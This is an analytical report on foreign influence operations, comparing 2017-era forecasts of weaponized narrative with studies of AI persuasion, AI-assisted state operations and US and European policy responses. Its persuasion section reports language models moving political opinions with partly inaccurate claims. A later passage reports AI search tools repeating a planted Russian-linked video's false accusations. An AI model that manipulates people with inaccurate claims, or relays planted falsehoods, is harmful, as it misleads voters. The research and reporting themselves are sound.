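*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a ten-day experiment on the feeds of 1,256 consenting users of X, formerly Twitter. The researchers used a language model to find posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility toward the other party, then re-ranked the feeds to show some users more of these posts and others fewer. This changed users' affective polarization, or how much they disliked the other side. Those who saw more of these posts also immediately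 felt sadder and angrier.

This experiment is good evidence for one step in the founders' argument, that media which favor strong emotion make divisions worse. Unlike the 2016 surveys, it can show causation, because the researchers changed the feeds. But ten days is too short to reveal the gradual damage that Allenby has in mind.

The experiment also worked by moving posts up and down a feed. A foreign attacker doesn't control the ranking on an American platform, but it can write material that the algorithm is likely to favor, or use fake accounts to make something look popular, a tactic Chessen described in 2017. The company that runs the platform has far more control, and could unintentionally make people more hostile to one another without any help from Russia.

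### Writing and tailoring messages

There is much more evidence on AI persuasion. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation. Models told simply to be as persuasive as they could moved opinions by about 8 points, while those told to use facts and evidence moved them by nearly 11.

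Personal tailoring, which was central to the 2017 forecasts, barely increased persuasion. The researchers gave models each person's starting opinion and the reasons behind it, and trained some on details such as age, gender and party. This added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. Conversation mattered more. Two of the models were 41% and 52% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. Conversation may already include much of the useful tailoring, because a chatbot can respond to whatever the person has just said. If so, Allenby correctly predicted that machines would adapt to individuals but overestimated how much they would need personal data collected beforehand.

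Telling the models to give information made them more persuasive than any of the seven alternative instructions, including storytelling and appeals to people's moral values. Across the experiments, models were also more persuasive when they made more checkable claims. These results cast some doubt on the idea that stories are what change people's minds. However, the conversations were short and about policy, and a story that shapes a person's identity over many years might work differently.

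The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But a model told to make up information was no more persuasive. The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of making so many claims. This partly supports the founders' view that large amounts of information overwhelm people's judgment, although here people changed their minds instead of retreating into a familiar story.

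A second large project tested chatbots on real elections. Before the 2024 presidential election, Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans to talk to a chatbot that supported either Trump or Kamala Harris. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and roughly a third of the effect remained a month later, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* by Vargiu and Nai (2025). They put the usual effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point of the vote. Trump supporters moved almost four points toward Harris and Harris supporters just over two toward Trump, Smithsonian magazine reported, while the average shift in Canada and Poland was about ten. Rand told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect". Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial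 intelligence* (2025), so they could resist, but they had also agreed to listen.

AI now persuades people better than skilled humans do in text conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. It also persuaded people to give more to charity than the canvassers did. Its advantage came from speed and volume. AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters they had coached.

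Most of this persuasion faded. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. A lasting shift of almost two points from one conversation is still impressive, but a campaign would have to bring people back repeatedly to keep the full effect.

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* found that written policy messages moved opinions by almost 10 points, and that labeling them as AI-written made no significant difference. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that AI is less persuasive when it seems partisan. This resembles the finding that Chinese state media made Americans less favorable toward China. An attacker may have more reason to hide whose side a message is on than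 to hide that a machine wrote it.

### Real operations and their reach

The influence operations that AI companies have documented are less futuristic than the forecasts. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes one Russian and one Iranian operation that the company stopped in October 2026. The Iranian operation used seven invented Western journalists and nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

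The Russian operation ran a fake research organization in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that it recruited local researchers who apparently had no idea who they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, but much of what the center published seems to have been the employees' own honest research. This is quite close to the front companies that the ASU workshop imagined, and far from its fully automated machines. Chessen had allowed for this, writing that a lot would depend on whether new AI tools were worth the cost compared with simple bots and human trolls.

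Another operation used a grievance many Americans already had. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described accounts, probably from China, that generated comments and images blaming data centers for higher electricity bills. OpenAI called this an attempt to manipulate a legitimate debate. OpenAI depends on data centers, so it has a stake in that debate, and critics of the industry could reasonably worry about being grouped with Chinese propagandists.

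Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Influence operations are one of the seven kinds of misuse it describes, and none of them used the company's most capable models. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, so they don't show how common such operations are. AI companies also see only what happens on their own services, and an operator can avoid them entirely by running a downloadable model. This is more worrying because Hackenburg and colleagues, in the 2025 persuasion study, made a small open model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o by training a second model to pick its most persuasive replies.

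Counts of fake journalists and articles measure an operation's output, not how many people read it or changed their minds. DiResta (2026) similarly writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but that their influence on public opinion remains uncertain.

Reach is the main obstacle. In their 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues note that the number of people who see a message usually varies far more than its persuasiveness. Their own participants were paid, and the conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Suppose a foreign chatbot persuaded one voter in a thousand to talk for that long. Even with the full effect of 12.9 points, average opinion across all voters would shift by about 0.013 points, and the shift would shrink to about 0.002 points after some months. That is a long way from subverting a society, though it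 could in theory decide a very close election.

The popular chatbots don't have this problem, because hundreds of millions of people choose to use them every week, sometimes to talk about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that this could give power to the companies that build them and decide which positions the chatbots argue for. A government that controlled such a company would have both the persuasive tool and the audience, which seems more dangerous than a troll farm with a better writing tool.

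### Falsehoods that chatbots repeat

An attacker who doesn't own a popular chatbot might still get false material into someone else's. On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. It was probably AI-generated and had links to Russia. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated some of its false claims, according to Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, she argues that this can give a false story more credibility than any social media post could.

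The episode is the closest match to Allenby's cognitive ecosystem. A voter could ask an ordinary question, get an answer from a familiar American company and absorb a Russian-linked falsehood without seeing the video. People are also bad at catching such errors. In the 2026 persuasion study, a chatbot's share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether people felt it had lied.

It is still one episode, and it doesn't show that the video's makers were targeting chatbots. They may have made it only for voters, and the AI tools picked it up afterward. To judge how much this matters, researchers would need to know how often chatbots repeat planted claims, how many people receive those answers and how many believe them.

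### How the forecasts have held up

The forecasts about what machines would be able to do have mostly come true, but the predicted effects on society have not happened so far. Chessen's ten-year forecast period ends in September 2027, and the workshop's stories are set mainly in 2028 and 2029.

| Forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Stories designed for each individual will manipulate voters (Allenby, 2017) | Partly true: AI can tailor messages and shift opinions, but personal data adds little |
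| People won't be able to tell machines from humans online (Chessen, 2017) | Largely true for short texts: in the labeling study, only 31% of people shown an unlabeled AI message thought AI had written it |
| Machines will produce most online speech (Chessen, 2017) | Unproven: AI writes a growing share of social media posts |
| Propagandists will fake video of politicians (Chessen, 2017) | True, as in the Texas Senate race |
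| Automated machines will adapt attacks to each person in real time (*Information Disorder Machines*, 2019 workshop) | Technically plausible, but the Russian operation in Latin America still relied heavily on people |
| Foreign states will act through front companies (*Information Disorder Machines*, 2019 workshop) | Partly true: the Latin American front was a fake research center |
| Machines will become part of how people think (Allenby, 2019 and 2021) | True in the ordinary sense that people ask chatbots about politics; control of their choices remains unproven |

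## The proposed responses and what governments did

Allenby thought the conflict had already started, so he wanted the United States to respond before it had a complete theory of weaponized narrative. His June 2017 white paper proposes a program over three time horizons, beginning with computer security and ending with a new American national story.

### Three time horizons

In the short term, Allenby wanted institutions to strengthen their cyberdefenses, which he compared to an immune system. These would counter an attacker's tools, such as email theft, but not the strategy behind them. He also wanted to expose the political groups that Russia funds abroad and the domestic causes that its bots promote. He did not expect the Russian government to care about the publicity, but thought the countries where those groups operate might.

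The medium-term work is to repair the economic, racial and religious divisions that attackers exploit, and to support mainstream media. Allenby thinks supporting mainstream media may achieve less than it did in the Cold War, because many people now get their news from social media, where bots keep false stories going.

For the long term he sets three tasks. Analysts need a theory of the new conflict, and he points out that they took years to develop a stable one for nuclear weapons. The country needs a new version of the American Dream, which he says has been fading since Vietnam. It also needs institutions that suit the new information environment. In Issues in Science and Technology he adds that the new story must address poor economic mobility, racial tension and intolerance of immigrants.

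Much of this would be worth doing even if Russia did nothing. The nuclear comparison is less helpful. Nuclear strategists could assume that a country would notice an attack and usually know who had launched it, but a country may not notice an influence operation for months, and researchers still disagree about what the 2016 campaign achieved.

### Retaliation

Allenby thought defense alone would not be enough and the United States needed offensive capabilities to deter further attacks, but he didn't want it to copy Russia. He argued that Russians already live among competing "alternate facts", so leaks about their leaders' secret deals would do little damage in Russia, and the government would neutralize them easily. He also argued that such a contest would spread the post-factual outlook that benefits the Russian government.

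He preferred to attack Russia's weaknesses. The United States could threaten to subsidize fracking, which would lower world oil prices and hurt an economy that depends on oil and gas. It could also support satirical comics in Eastern Europe and the Balkans who ridicule Putin, whose standing in Russia rests on his image as a strong man. Neither idea appears in the version Issues published that summer.

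Precedent counts against the fracking idea, since Russia interfered in the American election even though oil fell from about $115 a barrel in June 2014 to below $30 in January 2016. Cheap oil alone was not enough to stop the campaign, though nobody had tested the effect of offering Russia relief in return for better behavior. Allenby also doesn't explain how mocking Putin in comics published in the Balkans would damage his reputation among Russians.

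Allenby was also more cautious in June than he and Garreau had been in January, when they wrote in Defense One that the country must recognize weaponized narrative, defend against it and "put it to our own uses". The two positions are not quite contradictory, since Allenby thinks answering Russia in kind would fail but doesn't say it would be wrong in principle.

Peterson argues from principle that a democracy that used weaponized narrative in revenge would be acting against its own values and would lose legitimacy and influence abroad. He concedes that this may matter less as a conflict approaches total war.

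Peterson also describes what the United States did after the 2016 election. The Obama administration had considered sanctioning whole sectors of the Russian economy, disabling Russian networks with cyberattacks, and releasing embarrassing information about Putin. Instead, it sanctioned Russian intelligence organizations, expelled 35 diplomats, closed two Russian-owned properties, and allegedly hid cyberweapons in Russian networks for later use. Internet Research Agency accounts were still interacting with Americans on Twitter in late 2017, so this milder response didn't end the campaign, though nobody can know whether the harsher plan would have.

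The US military has used methods much closer to Russia's. Reuters revealed in 2024 that the military had used fake social media accounts, beginning in 2020, to turn Filipinos against China's Covid vaccine. The campaign risked discouraging people from getting vaccinated during a pandemic, and its exposure made it harder for the United States to condemn such operations by others.

Waldman and Havel (2022), in *Launching Narrative into the Information Battlefield*, suggest a middle course that would rule out invented events and fake sources in most cases. They want democratic militaries to tell true stories better, with plots and characters instead of pictures of equipment. Their model is Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya, the Belarusian opposition leader who ran for president after the government jailed her husband. But online attention to her peaked when the Belarusian government forced down an airliner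 to arrest an activist, so the government's conduct probably did more than good storytelling to attract that attention. The attention also did not remove President Lukashenko, who began a seventh term in 2025.

### Telling people about attacks

In September 2017, after Facebook disclosed that Russians had bought divisive political ads, Garreau told ASU Now that companies had a "patriotic and humanistic duty" to inform customers of an attack instantly. Facebook had taken almost a year to do so. It later told Congress that Russia-linked posts might have reached 126 million people, according to *War of the Words* (2017) in Issues in Science and Technology.

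Disclosure is a milder remedy than removal, because people can still read the material and judge it. But it is hard to do "instantly", because it takes time to establish who is behind an account, and a mistaken warning could discredit an honest speaker. In October 2020 Twitter blocked links to a New York Post story about Hunter Biden's laptop under its rules on hacked material, then reversed itself within days. An alert can also exaggerate a campaign's impact. The figure of 126 million counts people who might have seen a post. If Eady and colleagues are right that belief in Russia's success did some of the harm, a good alert would also include a note on how little is known about the effect.

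Companies have adopted a slower, voluntary version of Garreau's idea. OpenAI and Meta have published reports on foreign operations, usually after stopping them. Waiting gives them time to check the evidence, but they can stop publishing whenever they like. When the interviewer asked Garreau whether the government should regulate such material, he called it a "great question" and described the initiative's aims instead of answering.

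### An agency and a shared story

Peterson proposed reviving something like the United States Information Agency, which President Eisenhower created in 1953 to explain the country to foreign publics. The agency closed in 1999 after budget cuts, and the State Department took over its work. The new body would employ "cognitive soldiers", government and private-sector staff who would coordinate information work across the government, influence people abroad, and protect Americans from foreign influence.

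The domestic half is the dangerous one, because an agency that protects Americans' minds would have to decide which stories threaten them. For decades, US law restricted the old agency from distributing its material at home, though Congress loosened the rules in 2012. Peterson warns that a democracy would lose its legitimacy if it turned to surveillance and censorship. But he also writes that free speech is a means of upholding democracy and not an end in itself, and an official could use that reasoning to restrict any speech that seemed bad for democracy. Peterson would also have people report suspected attacks as they report crimes, and many would probably report their political opponents.

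In reply, he would rely on the public as much as possible. He recommends lessons in digital literacy, as in Estonia and Denmark, and as little control from the top as possible, which is hard to reconcile with a new central agency. Stoltz, in *How Our Enemies Are Attacking Us from Close Range*, similarly recommends exposing foreign manipulation, warning people about dangerous stories in advance and training them to be skeptical. Such measures leave the final judgment to the reader, but they are slow. Waldman and Havel expect the gains from education to take perhaps a generation.

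Ajit Maan told C4ISRNET that answering an enemy's narrative often "emboldens" it, so the West should develop its own. She added that successful narratives don't look constructed and seem to describe how things are. If a government announced a new national story, it would look constructed, and much of the country would see it as the ruling party's propaganda.

Allenby's essay in Issues offers a partial answer. He thinks national politics is too degraded to produce the story, so he looks to states, cities and private firms, which can experiment and adapt faster. If their experiments worked, Americans would have something real to be proud of, and nobody would have to invent a story. But this defense would be slow and indirect, and fifty states could just as easily produce several rival stories.

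The separation of civilian and military authority, which Allenby partly blames for the West's poor response, also hinders the proposed responses. But it keeps the armed forces out of domestic politics. Peterson's mixed agency would deliberately weaken that separation, and its staff could hardly look for foreign stories on American social media without monitoring Americans.

### The Global Engagement Center

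The State Department already had an office doing part of this job. It began as a counterterrorism unit and became the Global Engagement Center in 2016, with a new focus on propaganda from governments such as Russia's and China's, according to the Kyiv Independent's *US shuts down office combating Russian disinformation, Rubio says*. The initiative did not bring this about, since Allenby and Garreau's own January 2017 article mentions that lawmakers were about to authorize $160 million to counter Russian disinformation.

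Critics accused the Center of working inside the United States when it was supposed to work only abroad. After a 14-month investigation, the House Committee on Small Business (2024) reported that the Center had circumvented its foreign mandate, and that federal money had supported groups trying to cut off news outlets' revenue because of the outlets' lawful speech. The best-known case was a grant of about $100,000 to the Global Disinformation Index, a British organization. The grant was for work abroad, but the critics had a fair point, because the government was helping to fund a group that also rated American outlets.

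Some critics went much further, alleging that a "censorship-industrial complex" of agencies, academics, charities and technology companies was conspiring to suppress conservative speech. Type Investigations' *How Ideas of a Vast Censorship Network Moved From the Online Fringe* (2026) traces how this theory spread for a decade on far-right blogs and podcasts before it shaped government policy.

Official criticism hardened over the same period. In July 2024 the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) wrote to the Secretary of State that the Center's role was "important" but carried a risk of censorship. Congress let the Center's authority lapse that December, and the State Department moved the work to a successor office, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed in April 2025. In *To Protect Free Speech, The Censorship-Industrial Complex Must Be Dismantled*, Rubio (2025) presented the closure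 as keeping a promise to free American speech. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Applauds Ending of Biden-Era Censorship Program* (2025), the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, now called the Center "an un-American assault on free speech".

Democrats replied that the closure would leave the field to Russia and China, according to KSL's *US State Department closing office aimed at countering foreign disinformation*. The Next Move's *America's Information War Self-Own* describes the Center as a small office for tracking foreign propaganda and blames its end on "paranoia about censorship".

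In August 2026 Sarah Rogers, the under secretary for public diplomacy, posted documents that she said showed the Center helping to censor Americans during the 2020 election. *The "GEC Files" Don't Show a Censorship Operation* (DiResta, 2026) disputes this. DiResta is not a neutral judge, because she helped run the Election Integrity Partnership, the research project that Rogers accused of doing the censoring. But she linked to the full documents, which Representative Jim Jordan had released three years earlier. DiResta notes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that even the pro-Trump influencer to whom Rogers first offered the documents called them "nothingburgers".

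The strongest complaint against the Center was about its grants. Congress could have addressed it by barring the Center from funding groups that rate American media and requiring it to publish its contacts with platforms. Closing the Center ended the risk of abuse, but it also ended much of the work that both parties had once considered useful.

### The wider American retreat

Other agencies made cuts too. The Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) lists the main ones. The center is a law and policy institute that opposes the cuts, so the table also gives the administration's reasons.

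| Office | What happened | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| FBI task force on foreign influence | The administration closed it in early 2025 | To free resources and prevent abuse of prosecutors' powers |
| Foreign Malign Influence Center, under the Director of National Intelligence | Director Tulsi Gabbard announced cuts in August 2025, and many duties went to other offices | The center duplicated work done elsewhere |
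| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | It lost about a third of its workforce, reportedly including more than a dozen people who tracked foreign election disinformation | The agency had strayed from its mission into judging Americans' speech |

These offices did not serve only one party. The first Trump administration created the FBI task force, and the intelligence office had uncovered an Iranian operation against Trump.

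By October 2026, states and companies were reporting less federal help before the midterm elections, according to *Trump admin's retreat from foreign-influence fight is weakening US defenses, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The Brennan Center has urged states to fill the gap in election security, though few states can match federal intelligence on foreign governments. Allenby also wanted states to do more, but he hoped they would lead a national renewal.

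The loss of help matters, but it isn't evidence that foreign operations changed more votes, and the research on 2016 gives some reason to doubt that they did. The more certain harm is that the public and researchers will know less about what foreign governments are doing, which makes it easier to dismiss the threat or exaggerate it.

The government has meanwhile kept trying to persuade people abroad. In March 2026, Satter reported for Reuters that Rubio had told diplomats to counter anti-American propaganda, use the social media platform X and work with military psychological operations units. One of the five goals he gave them was "telling America's story", which is nearly the old Information Agency's motto. This is the closest the government has come to Peterson's proposal, though it gave the job to existing embassies.

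Klonick (2026), in *The State Department's X Directive and the End of Platform Independence*, objects that an official endorsement of one company's platform would once have been unthinkable. A writer in Lawfare adds that the Defense Department has very different goals from the State Department. Defenders can answer that psychological operations staff have supported embassies for decades, including in Colombia, as FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, notes. That is a good answer on the military's role abroad, but it doesn't settle how openly the embassies should work. The Guardian reported that they were to recruit local influencers to make American-funded messages seem homegrown. The experiment with Chinese influencers suggests that this could work better than official statements, but if audiences can't find out who is paying, it also comes uncomfortably close to what Russia did in Latin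 America.

The State Department also still analyzes some foreign propaganda, according to Intelligence Online's *Influenceurs, décentralisation… la stratégie de contre-propagande de Marco Rubio remodelée* (2026). The dispute over censorship continues too. Crozier's *USAID quietly replaced Disinformation Governance Board* (December 4, 2026) reports on documents that he says show the agency planning work similar to that of a Homeland Security board that collapsed in 2022, while trying to avoid the same backlash.

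### Europe's rules

The European Union has relied more on law. Its Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since 2023, requires them to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, keep public records of advertisements and give researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Act makes part of what Garreau saw as a patriotic duty legally binding, but it doesn't require platforms to alert users the moment an attack begins.

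In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for using misleading verification badges, keeping a poor advertising archive and obstructing researchers' access to data. None of these charges required the Commission to decide which political opinions were true. Rubio still called the fine an attack on American platforms and the American people. Critics have a better case against companies' duty to reduce risks to public debate, because a cautious company might remove lawful posts to avoid a penalty.

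Romania went much further than the Act requires. In December 2024 its constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence reports described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the winner, Călin Georgescu. The authorities later barred him from the new election. The court may have stopped an unfair contest, but it canceled millions of votes without any reliable measure of how many the campaign had changed. The annulment could also have helped any foreign power that wanted Romanians to distrust their elections.

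The Commission's European Democracy Shield, announced in November 2025, is gentler. It includes a center where EU members can share information about foreign manipulation, a network of fact-checkers, and support for independent journalism and media literacy. These measures closely resemble Allenby's medium-term program, though that is not evidence that he influenced them. Participation in the center is voluntary, so its usefulness will depend on whether governments share what they know while a campaign is still running.
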